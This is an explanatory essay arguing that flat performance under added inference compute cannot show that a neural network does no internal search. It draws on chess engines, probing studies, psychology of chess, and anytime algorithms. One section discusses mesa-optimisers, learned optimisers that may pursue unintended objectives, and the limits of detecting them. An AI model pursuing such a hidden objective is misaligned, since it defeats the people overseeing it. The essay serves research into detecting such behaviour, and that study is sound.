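# Why flat returns to added inference compute cannot certify the absence of internal search

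## What search means and why extra compute is used to look for it

In artificial intelligence, search means generating several candidate plans or answers, scoring each by its predicted outcome, and choosing by score. Chess engines have worked this way for decades, and they play better with more time per move. Many trained neural networks now play chess or solve puzzles without a search procedure written by a programmer, but some of them may have learned to search within their own layers. A common way to find out is to give a network more computation and see whether its answers improve. If they do, search is one plausible explanation. If they don't, the network may still be searching internally. Ruling that out requires assumptions about how search behaves, and some systems that search violate them.

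### Search, plans and look-ahead

Suppose three people leave the same office for the same railway station. Ana pictures the river path, the high street and the park, guesses how long each would take, and sets off on the quickest. Ben pictures only the high street and follows it in his mind to the roadworks at the far end, so he crosses to the other pavement now. Chloe turns left at the post office because that is her rule. An observer might see all three walk down the same streets.

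Ana searched. Ben did not search, because he compared nothing, but he did have a plan, which is a represented sequence of future actions that influences what one does. He also used look-ahead, since he represented a future state and let it shape his present step. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it requires only a single imagined line. Chloe used neither. With an extra minute before leaving, Ana could picture a fourth route or improve her guesses, while Chloe would still turn left, because her rule gives the same result however long she waits. This difference is the reason for using extra computation to detect search.

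Researchers' definitions differ slightly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search much as above, but adds that the competing plans may be partial and that a network may judge them by heuristics instead of an exact model of the world. (Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.) *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard, which it calls planning. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. A system that drafts one plan, finds a fault and repairs it would meet that standard without ever comparing two plans and choosing the better one.

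Chess research also illustrates the gap between look-ahead and search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a strong chess network represents future moves and relies on them to output its current move. They list as a limitation that they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same kind of network considers more than one sequence of moves. That is still not search in the strict sense, which also requires scoring each sequence and choosing based on the scores.

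The strict definition may also be too narrow for some cases that matter. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that people rarely list complete solutions and grade them. Someone planning a long journey works out early that any good plan includes a flight and a trip to the airport. This constraint rules out most of the alternatives. A network that searched over constraints, or over threats on a chessboard, might never represent a complete sequence of candidate moves, so anyone looking inside it for a list of candidate moves would find nothing.

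### Internal and external search

External search is search run by separate code that calls a network for proposals or scores. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the chess systems AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. The program starts from the current position and follows promising moves down a tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It calls the network to value that position, passes the value back up the branch, and starts again from the top. Each trip down and back is one simulation. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move best supported by the accumulated results.

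A network can also run without this program by playing the move it rates highest. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in a tournament using Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. AlphaZero's move-proposing network scored 1777 alone, while the full system scored 2470 with 400 simulations per move. For Leela Chess Zero, the figures were 2292 and 2858. These gaps show how much the surrounding program contributes, but not what happens inside the network when it plays alone.

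Internal search would be search carried out by the network's own activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input. If it exists, the network learned it in training rather than having it programmed in, so reading the network's code would not reveal it.

In what follows, "internal search" means search in a model's activations only. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) uses the term differently. It describes a language model trained to write out a search tree as text, move by move with values attached, before it names its choice. No outside program steers the model, but anyone can check the search because it is written out. In 99.6% of a sample of 5,980 positions, the written tree had the shape that the prompt asked for. There is no such transcript for search in the activations.

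### Inference compute and the returns curve

Inference compute is the computation a trained system spends on answering one input. Its units are simulations for tree search, tokens for a language model that writes out its reasoning, and repeated passes for a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself. A returns curve plots performance against inference compute.

Schultz and colleagues used their game-playing language model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, varied the number of simulations per chess move, and rated every version in one large tournament.

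| Simulations per move | Tournament Elo | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 1367 | |
| 100 | 1435 | 68 |
| 250 | 1542 | 107 |
| 500 | 1592 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 74 |

Schultz and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the simulations adds very roughly the same number of points. The last three rows fit that loosely, with gains of between 41 and 74 points per doubling. So even in a system known to search, because its designers wrote the search, returns per unit of computation fall steeply. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 simulations takes ten times as many added simulations as going from none to 100, for about the same improvement.

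A system has flat returns when its curve shows no measurable improvement over the range of compute the experimenter tried. A tournament with few games could miss a gain of 41 points, and a test that stopped at 100 simulations would have missed most of the rise.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Why should search and sensitivity to compute go together at all? The clearest account comes from Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture. Direct optimisation works out each case afresh. Given a situation x and a way U of scoring possible answers a, it computes

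â(x) = the a that maximises U(x, a)

at the moment of decision. Monte Carlo tree search is Millidge's standard example, since it builds a new tree for every move. Amortised optimisation moves the work into training. It starts from a collection of situations paired with good answers y, and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f so that, on average over the collection, f(x; φ) comes as close as possible to y. A new case then costs one evaluation of f. The notation here is simpler than Millidge's, which comes from Bayesian statistics and which a commenter under the post found confusing, but the contrast is the same.

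The word "amortised" comes from the idea of spreading a large initial cost over many later uses. Amos (2022) writes in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that amortised methods exploit the structure that similar problems share, and that they solve some problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that start from scratch.

The chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues illustrates this trade-off. They had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, score about 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which took roughly 8,864 days of computation on a single processor. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, with no tree search during play. To choose a move, the system runs the network on every legal move and takes the one with the highest predicted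 score. Under the definition given earlier, this is an external search one move deep, with everything beyond the first move amortised, even though Ruoss and colleagues call the system searchless.

Millidge's distinction implies that direct and amortised optimisers respond differently to extra compute. A direct optimiser can always use more to search a deeper or wider tree, and with unlimited compute it would find the best answer. An amortised optimiser benefits from extra compute during training, and with unlimited compute it would converge on the best possible model of the answers in its training data. Extra compute doesn't help it at the moment of decision, because evaluating the same function twice on the same input returns the same output. Rising returns are therefore evidence of direct optimisation, and flat returns seem to be evidence against it.

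Real systems mix direct and amortised optimisation. AlphaGo, a Go program, used amortised guesses from its learned networks to direct its tree search, and Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid as well. In a follow-up also called *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*, DragonGod prefers to treat them as two ends of a spectrum.

Millidge also suggests that the best way to produce the right answer to some problems may be to solve them directly, in which case training could build a direct optimiser inside the learned function f. He calls this "definitely a possibility", though he suspects that a fixed-length forward pass makes a powerful optimiser hard to build, and he describes himself as fairly uncertain. If this can happen, the label "amortised" describes how a system acquired its answers but leaves open what f does between input and output. That weakens the prediction about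 compute, because a network could search inside f and still have no way to spend more computation on a given input.

### Why safety researchers care

Much of the interest in internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible parameter settings for a network. They call a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". DragonGod's readers noticed the overlap with Millidge's vocabulary, and one remarked that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. However, a programmer can write a direct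 optimiser by hand, whereas a mesa-optimiser must be learned.

The definition concerns a system's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, repeated on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the definition of optimisation is mechanistic, based on what goes on inside the system. So good behaviour, however impressive, cannot settle whether a network is a mesa-optimiser.

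Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network might carry out powerful optimisation that nobody intended, and that it might optimise for the wrong thing. Their example of the second is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head competently for the red objects. They add in a footnote that they assume search is enough to expect coherent objectives of this kind, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

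They also explain why training might produce search at all, with a toy model that fits neatly beside the idea of amortisation. Suppose that training can supply P units of optimisation and must cover N different situations, each needing its own policy. Suppose too that f(x) of those units go into finding a network able to do x units of optimisation for itself at run time. Each situation then receives

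(P − f(x)) / N + x

units in total. Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, while the network can apply the whole of x to whichever situation it faces. As N grows the first term shrinks towards nothing, and search at run time becomes the better bargain. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. They also expect a penalty on running time to push the other way, towards answers prepared in advance.

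Evidence that a system does no internal search would therefore be welcome, and some arguments that a system is a tool and not an agent depend on that claim. Millidge similarly argues that amortised systems are likely to be much safer overall, because their behaviour should stay close to their training data and sudden jumps in capability are less likely. His argument depends on the learned function containing no direct optimiser, so it matters how anyone could tell whether it contains one.

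### Looking inside

A returns curve is attractive evidence because it requires no access to a network's activations. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Guez and colleagues concluded in 2019 that their Sokoban agent planned internally, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra time at the start. Researchers can instead examine the activations, which takes more work but can answer more specific questions.

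One tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations using learned weights, then picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 parameters and compared them with probes that received only the raw puzzle board. If the probe on the activations does far better than the one on the board, the network has probably already computed the information.

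A probe may find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe that appears to read "king safety" from a chess network but may instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which tends to vary with king safety. Causal intervention addresses this problem by changing chosen activations and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Taufeeque and colleagues changed their Sokoban agent's activations just enough to raise a probe's score for a chosen answer to a set level, then observed what the agent did. Their probe for which box the agent would push next predicted fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 74.2 out of 100. But rewriting the same information changed the agent's action to match in only 5.5% of cases on average.

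Activation patching is another form of intervention. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a chess position that altered which move was best. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activations at one square and one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability the network assigns to the right move drops sharply, the replaced activations carried information needed to choose it. To avoid testing only shallow pattern-matching, they chose changes that made little difference to a weaker network.

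Negative results from these methods are hard to interpret. An edit may fail because the network ignores the edited information, or because other activations still hold the old, conflicting version. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect the second happened in some of their tests. A probe can find only information stored in a form it can read, so NicholasKees and janus warn that a failed probe gives little evidence about whether the network generates candidates in some other form.

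## The argument from flat returns to no search

The full argument that a flat returns curve shows a system does no search has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If a system searches, more inference compute improves its results.
2. More inference compute does not improve this system's results.
3. Therefore, this system does not search.

The conclusion follows from the premises by modus tollens. Here is another argument of the same form: if it had rained, the pavement would be wet; the pavement is dry; so it has not rained. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of such an argument must, to be consistent, reject at least one premise. In the rain example, an awning over the pavement would be a good reason to reject the first premise.

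The argument from rising returns is logically weaker. Search could explain why an agent improves with extra compute, but so could other processes, just as a street cleaner could explain a wet pavement as well as rain could. Researchers who infer search from improvement are offering it as the best explanation, and careful ones hedge. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the evidence strongly suggests their Sokoban agent searches, but that they cannot rule out multi-step heuristics. Such heuristics take several steps to compute, so they could also benefit from extra time, without comparing plans.

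The negative argument therefore looks like the better of the two. However, it demands more of its first premise. Suppose that nine in ten searching systems gain from extra compute. A gain would still be a sign of search. A flat curve could not prove the absence of search, because the system might be the tenth. (How far it should lower anyone's confidence is a question of probabilities.)

### Where the first premise comes from

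Citing a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, Taufeeque and colleagues state something close to the first premise as a general fact: search algorithms "perform better the more plans they can evaluate". They use this claim to interpret an agent that improved when it had more time. The flat-returns argument applies the same claim to a system that does not improve, and concludes that the system does not search.

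They also make an argument of the same logical form from a different premise, that an agent that improves a plan by searching must represent the plan somewhere. They say that if they had found no such representation, they would have had to discard the theory that the agent searches. The premise is hard to dispute, since a system can't compare plans that it doesn't represent in any form. But it is hard to show that no representation exists, because a probe can miss one. In the argument from flat returns, it is fairly easy to check whether a system improves with more compute, but the premise that every searching system would improve is doubtful.

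The second premise can also be wrong, since a small sample or a short range of compute can hide a real gain. More test problems and longer runs reduce this risk, but they can't correct a false first premise, so the argument depends mainly on that premise.

The premise is also ambiguous. On a generous reading, it means that some amount of extra compute would improve a searching system on some task. Millidge's claim that a direct optimiser with unlimited compute would find the best answer is of this kind. Many people would accept the premise in this form, but a flat curve doesn't contradict it, because the improvement may appear only beyond the range tested or on harder problems. On a strict reading, the premise means that the extra compute in this test would improve this system's score on these problems. A flat curve does contradict that, but it is a much stronger claim. The argument works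 only if the strict reading is true of the system under test.

### Five conditions

Taufeeque and colleagues' sentence is about the number of plans a search evaluates, whereas the first premise is about the compute given to a whole system and the system's resulting score. The premise follows from the sentence only if five conditions hold.

Suppose Ana compares three routes to the station before setting off. Given an extra minute to think, she takes a route that is no quicker than the one she chose without it.

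1. *The extra compute reaches the search.* Ana may spend the minute looking for her umbrella. In a program, extra running time may go to a part that has nothing to do with search, and a network with a fixed number of layers has no way to take extra compute at all.
2. *The procedure can use more steps.* Ana may always compare three routes and then stop. A programmer may have written a depth limit into the code, or a network may never have learned in training to do anything useful with additional steps.
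3. *The scoring is good enough for more search to help.* Ana may picture a fourth route, wrongly judge it the quickest and take it. A search picks whatever scores highest, so every new candidate is also a new chance for an overrated one to win.
4. *The result of the search determines the output.* Ana may discover a better route and then follow her colleagues down the usual one.
5. *The task leaves room to improve.* The route that Ana chose at first may already be the quickest, in which case no amount of thought will find a better one.

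The first premise is much more plausible when it includes these conditions. If a system searches and all five conditions hold, then more compute improves its results. But a flat curve then shows only that either the system does not search or at least one condition fails. To conclude that the system does not search, an experimenter has to show that every condition holds.

That is feasible when the search is external, because the programmer can read the code to see where the extra time goes, whether there is a depth limit, and what happens to the chosen move. It is much harder when the question is whether a network searches internally. An experimenter can still check for room to improve by including problems that the network fails and a stronger solver solves. But the other four conditions concern the search itself. To confirm that extra computation would reach it, or that its scores are accurate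 enough, the experimenter would need to know where in the activations the search takes place and how it works, and would therefore already know that it exists without a returns curve.

An experimenter who doesn't know whether a search exists can still ask what would happen if there were one. For example, a network that had learned to search in training would probably have learned a scoring method that helped on the training problems, so it's fair to guess that the method also works well on similar problems. Such reasoning can make a condition likely, but it relies on assumptions about how networks learn to search, which the flat curve doesn't support.

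### Four programs with the same flat curve

An invented example shows how a program can search and still produce a flat curve. In a set of 100 puzzles, 40 require a program to look one move ahead, 35 require two moves, 15 require three and 10 require four. One minute is enough to search three moves ahead, and ten minutes is enough for four. An experimenter tests four programs at both time limits.

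| Program | Method | Puzzles in the test | Solved in 1 minute | Solved in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always searches exactly three moves ahead | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| B | Searches as far ahead as time allows | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | Searches up to four moves ahead, with faulty scores | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| D | Looks up stored answers | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Program A solves every puzzle that needs at most three moves of look-ahead, for a total of 40 + 35 + 15 = 90. It then stops, leaving the other nine minutes unused, because its procedure cannot use more steps.

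Program B has no such limit, but the experimenter has left out the ten puzzles that need four moves. B solves all the other 90 within a minute, so more time can't raise its score. On the full set, its score would have risen from 90 to 100.

Program C does use the extra time. With ten minutes it reaches the fourth move and solves five more puzzles, all among the ten hardest. But because its scores for positions that far ahead are unreliable, it also abandons the right move in five puzzles that it solved in a minute, so its total stays at 90.

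Program D stores one answer for each of the 90 easier puzzles. It never generates a candidate or scores anything. Its curve is flat because it doesn't search, which is how the flat-returns argument explains a flat curve. But the other three programs all search, and their curves are just as flat.

Hypothetical programs E and F each break one of the remaining two conditions. Program E could search deeper with more time, but its operating system spends the extra nine minutes redrawing the board. Program F searches as far ahead as time allows, then discards the result and plays D's stored answer. Both solve 90 puzzles at either time limit. A search that doesn't affect the output can still matter, because a programmer could connect F's search to its output by changing one line, and a network might use its search on some inputs but not others.

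Further tests could tell some of these programs apart. With only enough time for one move, B would solve 40 of its 90 puzzles and C would solve 40 of its 100. With enough time for two moves, each would solve 75. Both curves rise before they flatten, but the original test started too late to catch the rise. Comparing results puzzle by puzzle would also distinguish C, because ten of its answers change between right and wrong even though the total stays the same.

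Neither check separates A from D. Program A takes its full minute whatever limit the experimenter sets, and it solves the same 90 puzzles as D every time. A fresh set of 100 puzzles with the same mix of difficulty would separate them, because A would solve 90 and D would solve none except any that happened to be on its list. But this test doesn't involve extra compute. It would also fail to identify a more capable program that doesn't search, such as a network that had learned general rules from millions of solved puzzles and could solve new ones well.

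Program A would solve nothing without search, while D doesn't depend on search at all. They have the same returns curve because the curve measures only how much *additional* search would help, not how much a system's performance depends on the search it already does. These two quantities are easy to confuse, and the confusion affects an older debate about human chess players.

### Thinking time in human chess

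Psychologists have used similar reasoning to study chess experts, although they took thinking time away instead of adding it. The debate goes back to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. Gobet and Charness (2006) recount in *Expertise in Chess* that he found little difference in how much top grandmasters and weaker but still strong players searched. Both groups looked about equally far ahead and considered similar numbers of positions, but the grandmasters chose better moves and chose them faster. De Groot remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

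In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained such results by pattern recognition. A master has stored very many familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and recognising one brings to mind what to play and what to expect. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued instead that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and evaluation.

Thinking time seemed to offer a way to tell whether chess masters rely more on recognition or on search, because recognition is fast and search is slow. If a master plays almost as well with much less time, he must rely mostly on recognition. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, applied this reasoning to Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player. Kasparov had played matches against national teams, facing between four and eight opponents at once, so he had little time for each move. He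 played only slightly below his usual tournament level. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in top-level chess than search does.

Whether the drop was slight depends on what one compares it with. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, put it at 100 rating points and doubted that Kasparov would have called it slight. At the time of the matches, a loss of that size would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. But his median performance in these matches was still 2682 on a later count, and grandmaster level begins at about 2500.

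Lassiter's comment on the paper, *The Relative Contributions of Recognition and Search-Evaluation Processes to High-Level Chess Performance* (2000), appeared in the same journal. Gobet and Simon's reply came directly after it and added the results of four more matches.

Three years later, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst studied a larger set of games. This account of their work comes from *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, a reply by their opponent Gobet. Chabris and Hearst compared games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played at under 30 seconds per move on average, with slower games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They checked the moves with a strong chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

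| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid blindfold (no sight of the board) | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Players made significantly more blunders in fast games, both rapid and blindfold, than in classical games, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games was not statistically reliable. Chabris and Hearst described the decline in quality from classical to rapid play as "definite and substantial", and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon, or Gobet and Simon, had allowed. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), who re-examined the blindfold comparison, strongly endorsed the finding that less time lowers the quality of play.

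Gobet accepted that quality fell but considered the fall small. Thinking time had shrunk more than sixfold, while blunders had risen by only 36.5%, or less than 0.2 percentage points as a share of all moves. He argued that if search were the key to chess skill, and if players examine positions in proportion to the time they have, such a severe cut should have increased blunders more.

This argument requires an estimate of how much a sixfold cut would weaken a player that certainly depends on search. The tree-search chess program that Schultz and colleagues tested provides a rough estimate. It gained 41 to 74 Elo points per doubling, so a sixfold cut, or about 2.6 halvings, would lower its rating by about 105 to 190 points. If playing six opponents at once left Kasparov about a sixth of his usual time, his loss of 100 points was close to the low end of that range. The comparison is loose,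 because the program's ratings come from a different pool of players and people do not search as programs do. But it suggests that a player can rely heavily on search and still lose few points, since returns to search diminish so steeply. Gobet himself conceded that without quantitative predictions, or blunder rates for weaker players, nobody could say whether the increase was substantial.

The measurements also had problems. Chabris and Hearst criticised an earlier comparison of fast and slow chess in which two grandmasters judged the moves by eye. The grandmasters' ratings of the moves failed to distinguish masters from much weaker players even in normal games, so they could easily have missed the effect of less thinking time. Gobet objected in turn that counting blunders picks up only gross tactical mistakes, whereas top-level games may depend more on accumulated small errors. He also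 noted that a few players might account for most of the blunders.

Other researchers studied differences between players. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, reasoned that if fast processes explain much of the variation in skill, results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, should correlate highly with overall strength. Van Harreveld and colleagues found that ratings predicted the winner less well as time limits tightened, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. They inferred that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones, which goes against the idea that experts rely mainly on recognition.

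These researchers all accepted that chess masters search. Gobet wrote that the need to combine pattern recognition with search was not in dispute, and that Chase and Simon had described recognition as happening repeatedly during search. His computer model of a chess expert, SEARCH, works this way. At roughly grandmaster level, recognised patterns supply 85% of the moves it considers while looking ahead, and general rules of thumb supply the other 15%. Gobet and Simon (1998) titled a paper *Pattern recognition makes search possible*. Chabris and Hearst thought that both processes mattered and that the argument over which one dominates "appears currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless".

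The psychologists could assume that players search because players had described it aloud, move by move, since de Groot's experiments. They used time pressure only to estimate how much search mattered. Even for that purpose, time pressure has the same limitation as the curves of programs A and D. Kasparov presumably still looked ahead in the time he had at each board, so his 100-point loss reflects the search he had to give up but not whatever he gained from the search he still did.

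## Anytime algorithms and computations of fixed cost

A chess master who must move after thirty seconds instead of three minutes can still play a move, usually a decent one. A program stopped halfway through adding a column of figures has no total to report, and once it has finished, more time won't improve the total. Whether a procedure can make use of more or less time is a separate property from whether it searches, but the first premise of the flat-returns argument assumes that the two always occur together.

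### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) while studying robots that face varying deadlines. In one of their examples, objects are placed on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot must classify each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Since the robot can't predict when the next object will arrive, it needs a procedure that can give an answer at any moment.

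An anytime algorithm can be stopped at any moment with a usable answer, and the expected quality of that answer improves in a well-behaved way as running time grows. Dean and Boddy thought these two characteristics set such algorithms apart from traditional ones. They also listed a third, that a computer can suspend and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead.

A performance profile describes that growth by giving the quality of the answer, Q(t), after running time t. Dean and Boddy distinguished profiles in which quality rises linearly, rises linearly up to a ceiling, or rises ever more slowly, which they called diminishing returns. They also described "one-shot improvement", in which the procedure produces no answer until a fixed time and the same answer from then on. A returns curve is in effect an empirical estimate of a performance profile, averaged over the test problems, with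 compute in place of time.

Zilberstein's (1996) survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, lists further properties that designers should want in an anytime algorithm. The quality of its answer should be measurable, should never fall as time passes, and should improve fastest at the start. A procedure can search without having any of these properties.

Iterative deepening is one way to give a search the anytime property. *Memory Functions in Iterative-Deepening Search* (Reinefeld and Marsland, 1991) traces the technique to the late 1960s, when chess programmers wanted a reliable way to control how long their programs took. They could not predict when a search six moves deep would finish, so they had the program search one move deep, then start again and search two moves deep, then three, and so on. When time ran out, the program played the best move it had found so far.

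Starting again from the beginning sounds wasteful, but it costs little when each position offers many moves. Suppose there are always ten. A direct search to depth three examines 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 positions. Iterative deepening examines 10, then 110, then 1,110, for a total of 1,230, which is only 11% more. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, proved the general result. With b moves per position and a search to depth d, the total stays below

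b^d / (1 − 1/b)²

so the repeated work adds only a constant factor, however deep the search goes. Reinefeld and Marsland add that chess programs can even beat a direct search in this way, because each pass helps the program decide which moves to try first in the next.

The performance profile of such a program rises in steps. In the example, the program completes depth three after 1,230 positions and depth four after 12,340. If it uses only completed passes, its answer stays the same between those two points. An experimenter who raised its allowance from 2,000 positions to 10,000 would see no change, even though the program is an anytime algorithm and is searching throughout. In real games the steps come at different times in different positions, so the profile averaged over many positions is smoother.

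Iterative deepening doesn't always produce an anytime algorithm, because that depends on what counts as an answer. Korf also applied it to the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four tray. His program had to find the shortest solution. It solved all 100 of the random starting positions he tried, with a median time of 30 minutes. Until the program finished a puzzle, it had no solution to offer, and when it finished, the solution was already the shortest possible. On any single puzzle, this is one-shot improvement. (A curve for all 100 puzzles together would still rise, since some finish sooner than others.)

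Korf ran the same puzzles through A\*, a standard search method that keeps the positions it generates in memory. A\* solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 positions. It was searching, but it still would have solved none of the puzzles with another hour on the same machine.

### Contract algorithms

Some procedures can use more time only if the amount is set in advance. Suppose a program plans a robot's path by dividing the floor into a grid. Given an hour, it uses a fine grid and finds a good path, and given a minute, it uses a coarse grid and finds a rougher one. But if the operator stops the hour-long run after a minute, the program may have no path at all. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) calls such a procedure a contract algorithm. It must receive its time limit at the start, and it is guaranteed to produce a result only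 when that time is up. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al., 1999) points out that many useful AI techniques are contract algorithms.

Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that a contract algorithm may have trouble using spare time if the deadline moves back. The returns curve therefore depends on how the experimenter adds time. The results of a path planner of this kind improve when its budget is raised from one minute to ten minutes and then to an hour, but the curve is flat if the experimenter keeps the budget at one minute and waits longer, even though the program and its search are the same in both tests.

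A general way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it with a budget of 1 unit of time, then restart it with 2, 4, 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the result of the longest run that has finished. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when that run has used nearly all its time and produced nothing.

| Budget of the run about to finish | Total time used | Longest finished run | Time used ÷ longest finished run |
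|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

For example, just before the run with budget 8 ends, almost 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units have passed, and the best finished result comes from the run with budget 4. An algorithm that knew the deadline could have spent all that time on a single run. In general, just before a run of length 2^k ends, the total time is almost 2^(k+1) − 1 and the longest finished run is 2^(k−1). The ratio is just under 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches four as k grows but never reaches it.

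Researchers call the limiting value the acceleration ratio. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains it in terms of processor speed. On a processor four times as fast, the interruptible version would do as well as a single run planned with the deadline known in advance.

Doubling is also the best choice. If each run is r times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 when r is 2 and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3. Slower growth spends too much time on short runs that later ones replace, while faster growth risks being interrupted near the end of a very long run. Zilberstein et al. proved that no sequence of runs on a single processor achieves a ratio below 4, even if the lengths grow irregularly.

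So we can always turn a contract algorithm into an anytime algorithm using at most four times the computation. But the construction runs the procedure for lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the procedure must accept different budgets. The program in the earlier puzzle example always searches exactly three moves ahead and has no such setting. Repeated runs produce the same answer, and no schedule of them can make the search deeper.

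### Search without the anytime property

An algorithm can have the anytime property without searching. One method for finding the square root of 2 starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. The guesses run 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.4142 and soon match the true value to many decimal places. The method holds one guess at a time and never compares it with an alternative. Dean and Boddy mention this kind of iterative approximation as a large class of anytime algorithms, alongside heuristic search with variable look-ahead.

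The reverse case is search without the anytime property. For example, an agent in a long corridor can step left or right. Reaching the last cell on the right earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The agent must choose which way to go.

Value iteration is a standard planning algorithm for such problems. It gives every cell a value, which here starts at zero, and then improves all the values in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, it scores both possible moves from every cell:

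score of a move = immediate reward + 0.9 × current value of the cell it leads to

The higher of the two scores becomes the cell's new value. All cells change at once, using the values from the previous sweep.

| Sweeps completed | 1 cell from the reward | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | 5 cells | 6 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
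| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0 |

Each sweep carries value one cell further from the reward. The agent then takes whichever move scored higher in the last sweep. After five sweeps, an agent five cells away scores a step to the right at 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66 and a step to the left at 0, so it goes right. An agent six cells away scores both moves at 0, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

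After five sweeps of value iteration, the value of a cell equals the best result among all 32 possible sequences of five moves from that cell. The algorithm never writes out a whole sequence, because it drops the worse continuation at every cell as it goes. Anyone who finds this too indirect to count as search can instead imagine a program that lists all 32 sequences, predicts the reward from each, and takes the first move of the best one. The rest of the example works equally well for that program.

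Value iteration is an anytime algorithm when it is written as a loop. In a corridor with ten starting cells, five sweeps are enough to guide the agent to the goal from five of the cells, six sweeps from six, and ten sweeps from all ten. The performance profile rises in a straight line to a ceiling, like one of the classes of profile that Dean and Boddy describe.

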